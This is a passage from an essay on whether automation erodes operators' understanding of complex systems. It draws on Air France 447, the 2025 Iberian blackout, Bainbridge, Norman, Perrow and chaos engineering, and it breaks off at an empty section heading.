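The safety researcher René Amalberti described a "paradox of almost totally safe systems", in which the measures that keep a system safe in normal conditions can leave it vulnerable in unusual ones. *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) applies the idea to cockpits. Procedures and automatic limits keep pilots well inside the safe range, so they rarely experience how the aircraft behaves near the edge of that range or learn to recognise the signs that they are approaching it. When the protection is suddenly lost, as it was on Air France Flight 447, they have very little time to respond to an unfamiliar situation.

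Much of this agrees with Parameswaran's loop, and the record up to about 2015 seemed to support it. Oliver and colleagues cite figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, which show that 37 fatal loss-of-control accidents killed 1,242 people between 2010 and 2014, 43 per cent of all air accident deaths in the period. Most other kinds of accident had become rarer, but loss-of-control accidents had not, and several writers blamed the cockpit automation that had reduced the others.

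The trend since then has gone against the paradox. IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. At the earlier rate of more than seven fatal ones a year, a year with none would occur by chance less than once in a thousand years. Late investigations could still change the count, but the rate has surely fallen. Automatic limits may not be the reason, since American and European regulators also began requiring pilots to train in recovering from such upsets during the 2010s.

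Amalberti had also observed that accident rates in the safest industries seemed to level off at about five disasters per ten million units of activity, such as flights, or 0.5 per million. The ten-year average for all the jets in Airbus' statistics is now 0.09 per million, so if the units are comparable, the plateau was temporary.

Defenders of automation reply more simply that fewer people die in total. They can grant that automation causes some crashes and point out that it prevents more. Counting deaths instead of accidents also tests whether automation replaces many small disasters with a few large ones. IATA's figures for 2010–2014 imply about 580 deaths a year. The average for 2021–2025 was 198, according to the trade magazine Airways, even with 394 deaths in 2025. The pandemic reduced traffic at the start of the later period, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

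Amalberti could still be right about the accidents that remain. Pilots may be worse than their predecessors at handling rare emergencies, and passengers may still be safer because those emergencies have become so much rarer. The accident total is a reason for airlines to keep their automation, but it does not show whether they could also have better-prepared pilots.

### The Iberian blackout

Parameswaran had already accepted aviation as an exception to his argument, because he considered an airliner less complex than a social system. A national power grid is closer to the systems his argument is about, since it connects thousands of separately owned machines through one set of wires. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about ninety seconds, cutting off power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the investigators'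 final report in March 2026.

The cause was high voltage, which had never before produced a major blackout. Spain's main network runs at a nominal 400 kilovolts. Its operators keep the voltage in bounds using reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. In *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, the power engineer Bialek (2026) explains that coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage. A long power line does both, but when it carries little current it supplies more reactive power than it absorbs, so the voltage tends to rise. Voltage also needs correcting locally, because reactive power does not travel well.

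In the half hour before the collapse, the grid went through two episodes of rhythmic swings in voltage and power. The first began at 12:03 and came from the electronic controls of a renewable power plant in southern Spain. The second, at 12:19, was a well-known slow swing of Iberian generators against those in eastern Europe. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, followed a protocol shared with its French counterpart. Its operators reconnected ten power lines and cut exports to France. They also disconnected some of the coils, called shunt reactors, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. The swings died away, but all these measures raised the voltage.

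Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the panel's account of the last ninety seconds. From 12:32:00 large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada switched off automatically because of the high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more within two seconds. Each loss reduced both the absorption of reactive power and the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. By 12:33:24 Spain and Portugal had lost their last link with the rest of Europe.

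An automatic defence disconnected customers to balance supply and demand, as its designers intended it to do in a power shortage. Bialek notes that this raised the voltage further, since many customers' machines absorb reactive power, although the blackout would have happened anyway.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides, lists the gaps in voltage control. Renewable plants did not respond to voltage. Some conventional power stations failed to follow their reactive-power targets closely enough, and faced no penalty. Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left almost no margin before generators disconnected. Some generators had protective settings that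 disconnected them even earlier than the rules permitted.

The operators could not see much of this. pv magazine reports that they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. The companies that run local networks also had no output data for generators below 1 megawatt, which are mostly rooftop solar panels. A meter at a substation shows only demand minus local generation, so a reading of 100 megawatts can mean 100 megawatts of demand and no solar power, or 400 megawatts of demand and 300 of solar power. The two cases look identical until high voltage switches the panels off. As with the cart that has only a speedometer, the operators need another source of information, such as data from the panels themselves.

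In a year of investigation, the panel never learned why some generators had disconnected, because their owners had kept no fault records. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's description of parts of the grid as "not fully observable" to the operator.

This suggests that Spain had too little monitoring and control. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Its recommendations include automatic switching of shunt reactors, generators that respond to voltage, live displays of the reserves, and more sensors. Neighbouring countries already had some of these. France can connect about half its shunt reactors automatically. In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 megawatt help to control voltage, and Bialek points out that the country had no voltage problem until the cascade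 in Spain brought down its grid. Red Eléctrica had asked for a similar rule in Spain and was waiting for its regulator's approval, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

The companies involved still disagree about blame. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors and capacitors worked correctly and could not replace the quick response that generators were required to give the grid. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored, focuses more on the control room. It counts over a hundred manual switching actions that morning and warns that so many can impair operators' understanding of the situation. An automatic scheme would have spared them the work, but it could also have hidden how heavily the equipment was being used to hold the voltage, unless it was designed to report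 this.

Some of the evidence supports the backfire thesis. The first swing began in a plant's own controls, protective relays disconnected generators that the grid needed, and the steps taken against the swings helped cause the voltage problem. But people took those steps by hand, and most of the new complexity came from the switch to solar and wind power, not from earlier fixes, so it is not endogenous in the sense the thesis requires. The better evidence for Parameswaran concerns the future. Solar and wind plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on software. Bialek writes that engineers understand single inverters well but do not yet understand thousands of them running in parallel. Making every plant respond to voltage would have helped in April 2025, but it also adds thousands of controllers that can interact.

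### Scott's critics

Economists have made a similar case against Scott, arguing that he chose failures and overlooked the plans that worked. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, asks why Scott's book opens with German forests when England had a better outcome a century or so earlier. English farmers of the agricultural revolution experimented systematically with crop rotation, soil nutrients and the mix of crops and animals, and learned to sustain high yields. They too simplified and recorded nature, but they kept checking the results against the soil, and they saw each harvest within a year, while the foresters had to wait eighty years for theirs.

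In a 1999 review of the book, Paul Seabright, another economist, told the story of a wealthy couple who bought land in the Languedoc in the early 1970s with no experience of winemaking. Two professors, an expert on wine and a geologist, told them that by applying science carefully they could produce a wine to rival the best of Bordeaux. Critics later compared their wine with Château Lafite. Seabright found that nobody he told the story to expected it to end well. He thought that people are biased against stories in which textbook knowledge succeeds, but forget the bias when they board an aeroplane or their child falls ill.

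One vineyard is no stronger evidence than one forest, and Seabright presumably chose it because it succeeded. The wine expert, Émile Peynaud, had spent decades advising working estates in Bordeaux, so the couple were paying for his practical judgement as well as his textbook knowledge. The story works better as evidence that formal knowledge and metis can support each other.

DeLong argues that large companies are full of metis, the practical skill that comes from experience, whereas Scott feared that they destroy it, as states do. DeLong's examples range from the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode past a supermarket scanner to the experience that pilots gain in simulators. Both accept that some skills are not worth keeping, since few people who own matches miss lighting fires with flint. The simulator is the most relevant example for automation because pilots use a formal model to acquire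 a practical skill. Engineers can build a simulator only because they have measured and modelled the aircraft in great detail. But it trains pilots only for emergencies that somebody thought to include, and the airline in the Flight 124 incident added unreliable-airspeed exercises only afterwards.

DeLong blames central planning for the failures in Scott's cases. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued decades earlier that no central office can gather what people on the spot know, so decisions should stay with them. This diagnosis fits Spain's grid badly, because plant owners chose many of their own protective settings. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel was also concerned that electricity prices can prompt many solar plants to cut their output at once. Each owner could be acting sensibly on local knowledge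 while voltage across the network went out of control. Someone who agrees with Hayek could answer that Spain should have paid plants for controlling voltage and fined those that failed to, but the grid operator would still have to measure what each plant delivered.

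## The argument that poor feedback, not automation, is to blame

Parameswaran and the defenders of automation disagree about how much work machines should do. Many researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, think the amount matters less than what operators can see of the machine's behavior. On this view, operators lose track of an automated system because its designers gave them too little information about what it was doing. Better designs could provide that information without returning any work to the operators, and so could stop Parameswaran's loop at its second step, where the operator's feedback gets weaker.

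### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem this research tries to solve. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. They usually also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

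Taking over is hard partly because manual skill fades without practice, and partly because the operator starts without a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. They built up predictions and plans, which are more useful than a list of readings. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer must act before there is time to do this.

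Watching an automated system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even well-motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Some managers try to keep operators alert by making them log readings, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

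Bainbridge thought that operators could not properly check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator should overrule the computer. Bainbridge also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

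Automatic control can also "camouflage" a developing failure. Suppose a tank takes in and passes on 10 litres of water a second. A controller holds the level steady by adjusting an inlet valve, which can supply at most 20 litres a second. A leak starts and grows by 1 litre a second every hour. The controller opens the valve a little further each hour, so the level gauge does not move for ten hours. Then the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall, and the operator discovers a leak as large as the tank's normal flow. Someone working the valve by hand would probably have noticed in the first few hours that it had to be open further than usual.

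The valve's position showed the leak all along, and several of Bainbridge's remedies amount to displaying such information:

- Automatic equipment should watch for unusual movement in the things it adjusts, such as the valve, as well as in the result.
- It should fail obviously. Engineers often admire machines whose performance declines gradually, but a gradual decline is hard to notice.
- If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods they can follow and work at a pace they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.
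- The main readings should reach the control room by direct wiring, so that operators still have them if the computer's displays go blank.

Bainbridge's other remedies have little to do with feedback, so both sides of the later dispute can quote her. She suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for any display to help, and these need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant. She also suspected that the most successful automation, which rarely needs operators to intervene, would require the most spending on training.

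### Norman's co-pilot

In *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman took a clearer position, blaming inappropriate feedback and denying that there was too much automation. One of his examples was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. The crew had little warning and no time to work out what was wrong, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before they regained control. The autopilot had masked the failure, much as the controller hides the leak in the tank.

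Norman compared a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to a co-pilot. The flying is equally "automatic" for both captains, since neither is touching the controls. But a co-pilot who had to correct more and more to one side would eventually mention it, while the autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. Norman concluded that the captain's trouble came from this lack of feedback and had little to do with giving up the controls. He thought automation had reached an awkward middle level, where it could do routine work but couldn't handle every abnormality or report its own difficulties, and that designers could fix this by making it either less capable or more capable.

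The comparison is persuasive for faults that build up slowly, where an early remark gives the captain several minutes to think. It is less persuasive for sudden faults, because a captain who has not flown by hand for months may hear exactly what is wrong and still handle the aircraft badly.

### Modes and surprises

In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots who were learning to use computerised cockpits. They wrote about "automation surprises", in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. According to Oliver and colleagues, the crew then has to work out quickly what the technology is doing and what it will do next.

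Many of these surprises involve modes. A mode is a setting that changes what a control or display means, and a mode error is an action that would have been right in a different mode. A mode error may have caused the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The pilots used the same knob to set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. Investigators took seriously the possibility that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but were in the other mode, where "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, a descent about four times as steep as they intended. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked different.

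Sarter and Woods pointed out that modes had become harder to follow as automation grew more capable. On older equipment, the mode changed when somebody moved a switch. Newer systems also change mode by themselves, such as when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude, so pilots cannot keep track just by remembering what they pressed. This gives Parameswaran some support, since the extra modes came from adding functions to the automation. But Sarter and Woods favoured making mode changes conspicuous as the remedy.

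### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The fullest account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. Shortly after two the next morning, the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, in cloud and light turbulence. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

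An airliner's computers calculate its speed from the pressure of the oncoming air, measured by forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. The A330 has three. At 2:10:05 ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed on the left-hand display soon fell from about 275 knots to 60. Because the ice affected several probes at once, the computers had no reliable speed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off.

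The control laws, the rules by which the computers translate the pilots' commands, also changed. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The A330's normal law automatically limits this angle to prevent a stall. Without reliable speed readings, the computers switched to an "alternate law" that lacks this limit, so the aircraft could stall, and the crew had only a warning to help them avoid it.

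The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. He made large movements from side to side to level the wings and pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. A stall warning sounded briefly. The other co-pilot said they had lost the speed readings, read out the change to alternate law, and asked his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

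The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying selected full power and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The angle of attack soon exceeded 40 degrees and the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped because the measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots. Below that speed the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings, because the sensors need a good flow of air. The designers had included this rule to prevent false alarms. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the computers accepted the readings again, and the warning came back. At least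 twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

None of the three pilots said that the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the first fault, killing everyone on board.

### Two readings of the crash

Much of the evidence supports Norman. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the crew got no message about it. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots fear they were flying too fast. The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The two pilots' sidesticks moved independently, so the one asking for a descent could not easily see that his colleague was pulling back.

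The flight director gave the pilots misleading guidance, which was worse than giving none. Its two bars on the main display show the pilot where to point the nose. They disappeared when the measured speeds disagreed and came back automatically when enough of them agreed. Before the fault, the bars had guided the pilots to hold their cruising altitude. Ten seconds after the fault, the flight director briefly returned to that mode, but by 2:10:26 it had switched to holding a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later one of 1,400. Neither pilot called out the change. When the long stall warning began, the bars indicated that the nose should be slightly higher. BEA could not establish that the pilot was following them, but a mode change of the kind that worried Sarter and Woods had put a wrong instruction in the middle of his display.

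Parameswaran's essay on Macroresilience stressed a different piece of feedback, the warning that returned whenever the pilot did the right thing. This explains little of the accident, because BEA judged that recovery was doubtless already impossible by the time the warning began to stop and restart. Before that, the warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds and nobody had acted on it.

The other reading, that there was too much automation, better explains those 54 seconds. It fits Amalberti's paradox, since pilots hardly ever flew this aircraft without its protections. Macroresilience quotes a US Airways instructor as saying that none of the airline's 17 A330s had ever been in alternate law. The co-pilots had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and expecting the warning. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the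 margin before a stall is much smaller, so they had not lost this skill through disuse but had never acquired it.

This reading also explains why the crew seem not to have grasped that the aircraft could now stall, even though the screen reported the change to alternate law and the loss of protections, and one of the pilots read it aloud. This is awkward for Norman's argument, because the information did reach the crew. In Reason's terms, they were partly ignorant of what was happening because of the displays, and their experience had not taught them what the system could do.

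BEA compared the flight with seventeen others that had lost their airspeed in similar conditions. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. So the confusion on Flight 447 was normal for people faced with those displays. But earlier failures of this kind had not taken aircraft far from their flight paths, which is partly why the airline and the regulators thought the risk was under control. Poor feedback explains why the crew did not understand the fault, but the aircraft would not have crashed without the long pull on the stick. BEA attributed the first sharp movement to surprise and lack of practice at altitude. It listed several possible reasons why the pilot kept pulling, including stress and a wish to climb out of the cloud, but did not choose between them.

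BEA wanted regulators to consider a dedicated message for this kind of fault, an angle-of-attack display, and a flight director that would not reappear unless the crew took some action. It also wanted regular training in flying by hand near a stall, including at high altitude. Norman's paper suggests more capable automation, an option BEA did not pursue. Under the procedure for lost airspeed, pilots set a nose angle and an engine thrust from a table, and a computer could in principle do the same.

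### Interfaces that show what the automation is doing

The best-known series of experiments on whether better feedback helps operators tested ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente developed around 1990. A conventional control screen shows the state of each pump and valve, while an ecological one also shows the physical laws that connect them. For a tank, it might show the inflow, the outflow and the rate at which the level should be changing, next to the actual rate. If 10 litres a second go in and 7 come out, the tank should gain 3 litres a second. If it gains only 1, the operator can see that 2 litres a second are going somewhere else, even without a leak alarm.

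Vicente and his colleagues had people run a simulated plant with two heated water tanks, some using a conventional display and others an "ecological" display that also showed the balances of water and energy. In routine running the two groups did about equally well on average, though the ecological group was more consistent. Its main advantage was in diagnosing faults, which it tended to do faster and more accurately. The experiments were small and used a simple plant. One of them, which lasted six months, also found that people who read the ecological display without thinking about why it looked as it did could end up with a shallow knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge had already asked in 1983 how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they never had to think about it.

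A recent experiment with robots tested something closer to Norman's talkative co-pilot. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms that help people with impaired movement. The user steers with a joystick, and the robot guesses which object the user wants and helps to reach it. If a cup and a tissue lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell from the robot's movement which one it has guessed. Liu and colleagues changed the movement itself. Their robot gives each possible move a legibility score:

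```
legibility = log P(move, if the user wants the guessed object)
           − log P(move, if the user wants the likeliest rival)
```

The probabilities come from a simple model in which people prefer moves that bring them closer to their goal with little effort. If a move has a probability of 0.2 for someone who wants the tissue and 0.05 for someone who wants the cup, its legibility is log 4, or about 1.4. If both probabilities are 0.2, its legibility is zero because the move doesn't indicate which object the robot wants. The robot then picks the move with the best combination of legibility and progress, so it curves slightly away from the cup on its way to the tissue.

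Twenty people tried this in a two-dimensional simulation, steering a dot towards one of two targets only about 2 degrees apart as seen from the start. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people answered correctly in 54 per cent of trials, barely better than chance. This rose to 96 per cent with moderately legible movement and 99 per cent with very legible movement. People also steered less with legible movement, presumably because they could see when it was safe to let go. Some disliked the most legible version because they found it too assertive.

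In a second test, with a real robot arm and 15 people, users' control effort fell by 27 per cent, but reaching the object took 12 per cent longer, about 11 seconds instead of 10. This fits Bainbridge's recommendation of a less efficient method that a person can follow. However, both tests had only two targets, and neither examined what happens when the robot is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a clear and forceful movement could then make the mistake harder for the user to resist. An operator of an automated plant would most need the display when the automation is confidently wrong.

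Other designers want to put the feedback into the controls. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes switches and buttons that the automation can also move. A light switch would flip itself when the software turned off the light. A button that connects a generator to the grid would resist the operator's finger until the generator and grid were in step. Sound engineers already use mixing desks whose sliders move by themselves to match stored settings. The same idea would have helped on Flight 447, since linked control columns let each pilot feel what the other is doing. Goedicke and colleagues have built early prototypes but have not yet tested whether people control anything better with them.

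### Faults that nobody foresaw

A designer can provide a warning light only for a condition that somebody has anticipated. This limits the feedback argument, because a designer who understands a fault well enough to display it can often program the computer to deal with it. Bainbridge noted that a computer able to generate correct operating values for a display should also be able to do the monitoring. The operator is then left mostly with faults that nobody anticipated, which have no warning light. A display tailored to normal operation may even hide them. Simulators cannot reproduce unanticipated faults either, so Bainbridge wanted training to concentrate on general problem-solving strategies.

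Ecological displays avoid part of this difficulty. A water balance reveals a leak whether corrosion, a bad weld or a forklift truck caused it, because the designer needs to know only that water is conserved. Aircraft obey physical laws too. BEA calculated what an A330's computers would show if the aircraft were flying into a 30-knot headwind and ice reduced its measured speed from Mach 0.8 to 0.3. Satellite and inertial instruments would still give the true ground speed, so the computers would calculate a 249-knot tailwind. A display that showed these figures side by side could expose the false airspeed even if its designer did not know that ice crystals could cause the error.

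Software is harder to treat in this way because no law of physics determines when a computer should reject a sensor, change mode or silence an alarm. The designer has to realise that such a rule might matter to the operator, then find room for it on the screen. The rule that cut off the A330's stall warning below 60 knots did what its designers intended, but the pilots' manuals did not explain how the warning worked.

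## The argument that complex systems can never be fully understood

Several writers on technology doubt that anyone understands a large technical system as a whole. Because a designer can display only what somebody understands, they expect no design or display to restore full understanding to operators. Some of them would simplify the most dangerous systems or close them down, while others would keep the systems and train people to cope with surprises.

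### Winner's two kinds of complexity

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) thought that the things people make are no longer what they know best, though philosophers have long assumed they are. Every device depends on specialist knowledge that most of its users never acquire, and as knowledge grows, each person lacks more of it.

Winner called complexity "manifest" when it lies in a society's many specialised jobs and the connections between them. Booking a long journey, for example, might once have involved a travel agent and several clerks. Nobody could have described the whole arrangement, but each person could explain their own step. Complexity becomes "concealed" when a computer takes over the steps. This makes booking easier, but the process is harder to explain because the connections are now inside a machine.

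One objection is that such ignorance does no harm, since people can use a tap without understanding plumbing. Winner replied that this holds only while everything works, and that when a complex system goes wrong people hardly know where to begin. His reply is stronger for systems that no specialist understands as a whole than for taps, which a plumber can fix. Winner also looked for intellectual tools that would help people understand such systems as a whole, including systems theory and the artificial intelligence of the 1970s, but found none that did. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had hoped to reunite the sciences through mathematical laws common to all systems, but later complained that systems science had become another specialty.

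The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that a system can run well without anyone understanding the whole of it if each agency looks after one interest, makes small changes and bargains with the others. Winner pointed out that this works only if change is gradual. In some technical systems, trouble spreads within minutes, which leaves no time for bargaining.

### Perrow's normal accidents

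The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such systems after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) attributes the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures by itself. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

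*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) explains such events by two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot make sense of in time. In one of Perrow's examples, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, ran through a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. The designers had not meant to connect the tank to the engine room, and the crew had no way of knowing that the scrape had done so.

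The second property is tight coupling, a link between parts that leaves little time or slack before trouble in one reaches the next. The two properties make a grid, on which Perrow placed dozens of systems:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

Engineers can understand how a dam fails, though they may be unable to stop it. On an assembly line, a breakdown halfway along does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and half-finished goods can wait. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear plant, parts interact unexpectedly and operators have very little time to work out what is happening. The number of parts matters less than one might expect. Perrow did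 not consider the manufacture of fighter planes simple, but he called it linear because its steps follow a planned order.

Perrow thought that adding safety devices, the usual response to a dangerous system, could cause accidents. Each device is another part that can fail, and it adds connections to the parts around it. He cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers often add complexity to prevent several components from failing together, and that this complexity is itself a source of such failures. Spare components can also hide faults, as in Rasmussen's fallacy of defence in depth. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked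 the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow thought better management could not solve the problem either. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the top of the organisation sees the state of the whole system. But when the parts of a system interact in complex ways, control has to be decentralised, because only the people closest to the equipment can work out what a strange combination of small failures means. He doubted that control could be centralised and decentralised at the same time.

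Where an accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas, he therefore wanted owners to make the system's interactions more linear, loosen its coupling, reduce its scale or shut it down. Some of these changes are easy. *Accidents, Normal* points out that engineering does not require pools of spent nuclear fuel to sit on top of reactors, where a failure in one can reach the other.

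Dulac and colleagues accept the case against redundancy but think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he treated redundancy as almost the only way to make a system safer. An engineer can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. These measures require less understanding of the system than designing an operator's display does, so they are attractive if full understanding is impossible. They also resemble Perrow's advice to simplify and decouple, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how many systems such measures cannot help.

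### Working with a partial picture

The physician Richard Cook agreed with much of this diagnosis in his 1998 essay *How Complex Systems Fail*. Complex systems always contain faults, he wrote, and the mix of faults changes constantly. The systems keep running while partly broken because they have spare parts and because people adapt. Cook also thought that the remedies adopted after an accident usually add coupling and complexity. But he concluded that safety depends on the people who keep adjusting the system, and that they need experience of failure to do it well. Cook had medicine in mind, but when Allspaw and Cook (2010) republished the essay in a handbook on running websites, the engineer John Allspaw recalled being convinced at first that it had been written for that field.

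David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, argued that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly. Colleagues call this Woods' theorem, although nobody has proved it. It is plausible because the number of pairs of components that could interact grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500. An engineer who can keep track of 1,000 pairs can cover all of them in the smallest system, about a fifth in the next and 0.2 per cent in the largest. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because most pairs never interact and good designers limit the number that do. Perrow himself thought that most interactions are planned and visible, even in the most complex systems.

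SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports on a 2017 workshop at which engineers from three companies compared incidents that had surprised them. In one case, a company's main server became so slow that even simple typed commands took minutes. The engineers found nothing wrong with it and switched to a backup, which slowed down too. The trouble was in Logstash, a downstream program that collected activity records. It had started accepting messages only now and then, so unsent messages piled up on the main server.

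This would normally have done little harm, but the company had also installed a program that recorded every command an engineer typed, for audits and incident reviews. Each command had to wait while this program tried to write to the blocked log. A tool meant to make the engineers' work visible was stopping them from finding the fault, a small example of the backfire thesis. The engineers recovered by shutting Logstash down.

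In another case, an automatic update began to install a faulty version of the web server program across several hundred machines. The site stayed up because the updater was broken on a few of them, so they kept the old version. This closely fits Cook's description of systems that survive in a partly broken state.

In every case, the experts started with fragmentary mental models of the system and corrected them quickly as they searched. SNAFUcatchers treat this ability to correct a model quickly as the skill to protect. The evidence is limited, since each company chose its own incident and the workshop had no comparison group, but it shows that engineers can repair a system without first understanding all of it.

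Woods calls the ability to keep adjusting to new conditions "adaptive capacity". Fixing a known fault is worthwhile, even if it doesn't prepare a company for the next unknown one. In InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, the researcher Courtney Nash argues that a company that fixes the cause of its last incident and moves on has missed the point, because the same combination of faults probably won't recur. This goes too far, because individual faults often recur, even though the exact combination may be new. Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions before Air France 447.

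### Breaking things on purpose

People can't get experience of failure from a system that rarely fails, so some software companies cause small failures deliberately. This practice is called chaos engineering. Netflix made it popular in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are at their desks. A more controlled exercise on the logging fault could have run as follows:

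1. The team chooses a measure of normal service, such as the share of customers' requests that succeed within a second. Suppose this is usually 99.9 per cent.
2. It writes down a prediction that slow log collection will affect neither this figure nor the engineers' ability to type commands.
3. It picks one server that handles 1 per cent of the traffic, and a similar one to leave alone for comparison. It agrees to stop if the success rate falls below 99 per cent.
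4. It delays every message from the first server to the log collector for ten minutes.
5. An engineer who does not know what the team has done tries to find the fault, while the others compare the two servers.
6. The team removes the delay, checks that the server has recovered, fixes whatever surprised it and repeats the exercise.

When the log backed up, the typed commands would have started to hang, and the team would have learned about the connection with only one server slowed. But if the team had switched off the log collector, Logstash, instead of slowing it down, it would probably have found nothing, because shutting Logstash down cured the real fault. The team has to think of the right disturbance, as the author of a simulator exercise does, but it doesn't have to know the consequences as that author must, because the real system produces them.

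Chaos engineering could give operators the "teachable moments" that Parameswaran wanted, without removing any spare parts. It suits a website much better than a reactor, because a website's team can undo the damage in minutes. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl.

### The reply from the flight deck

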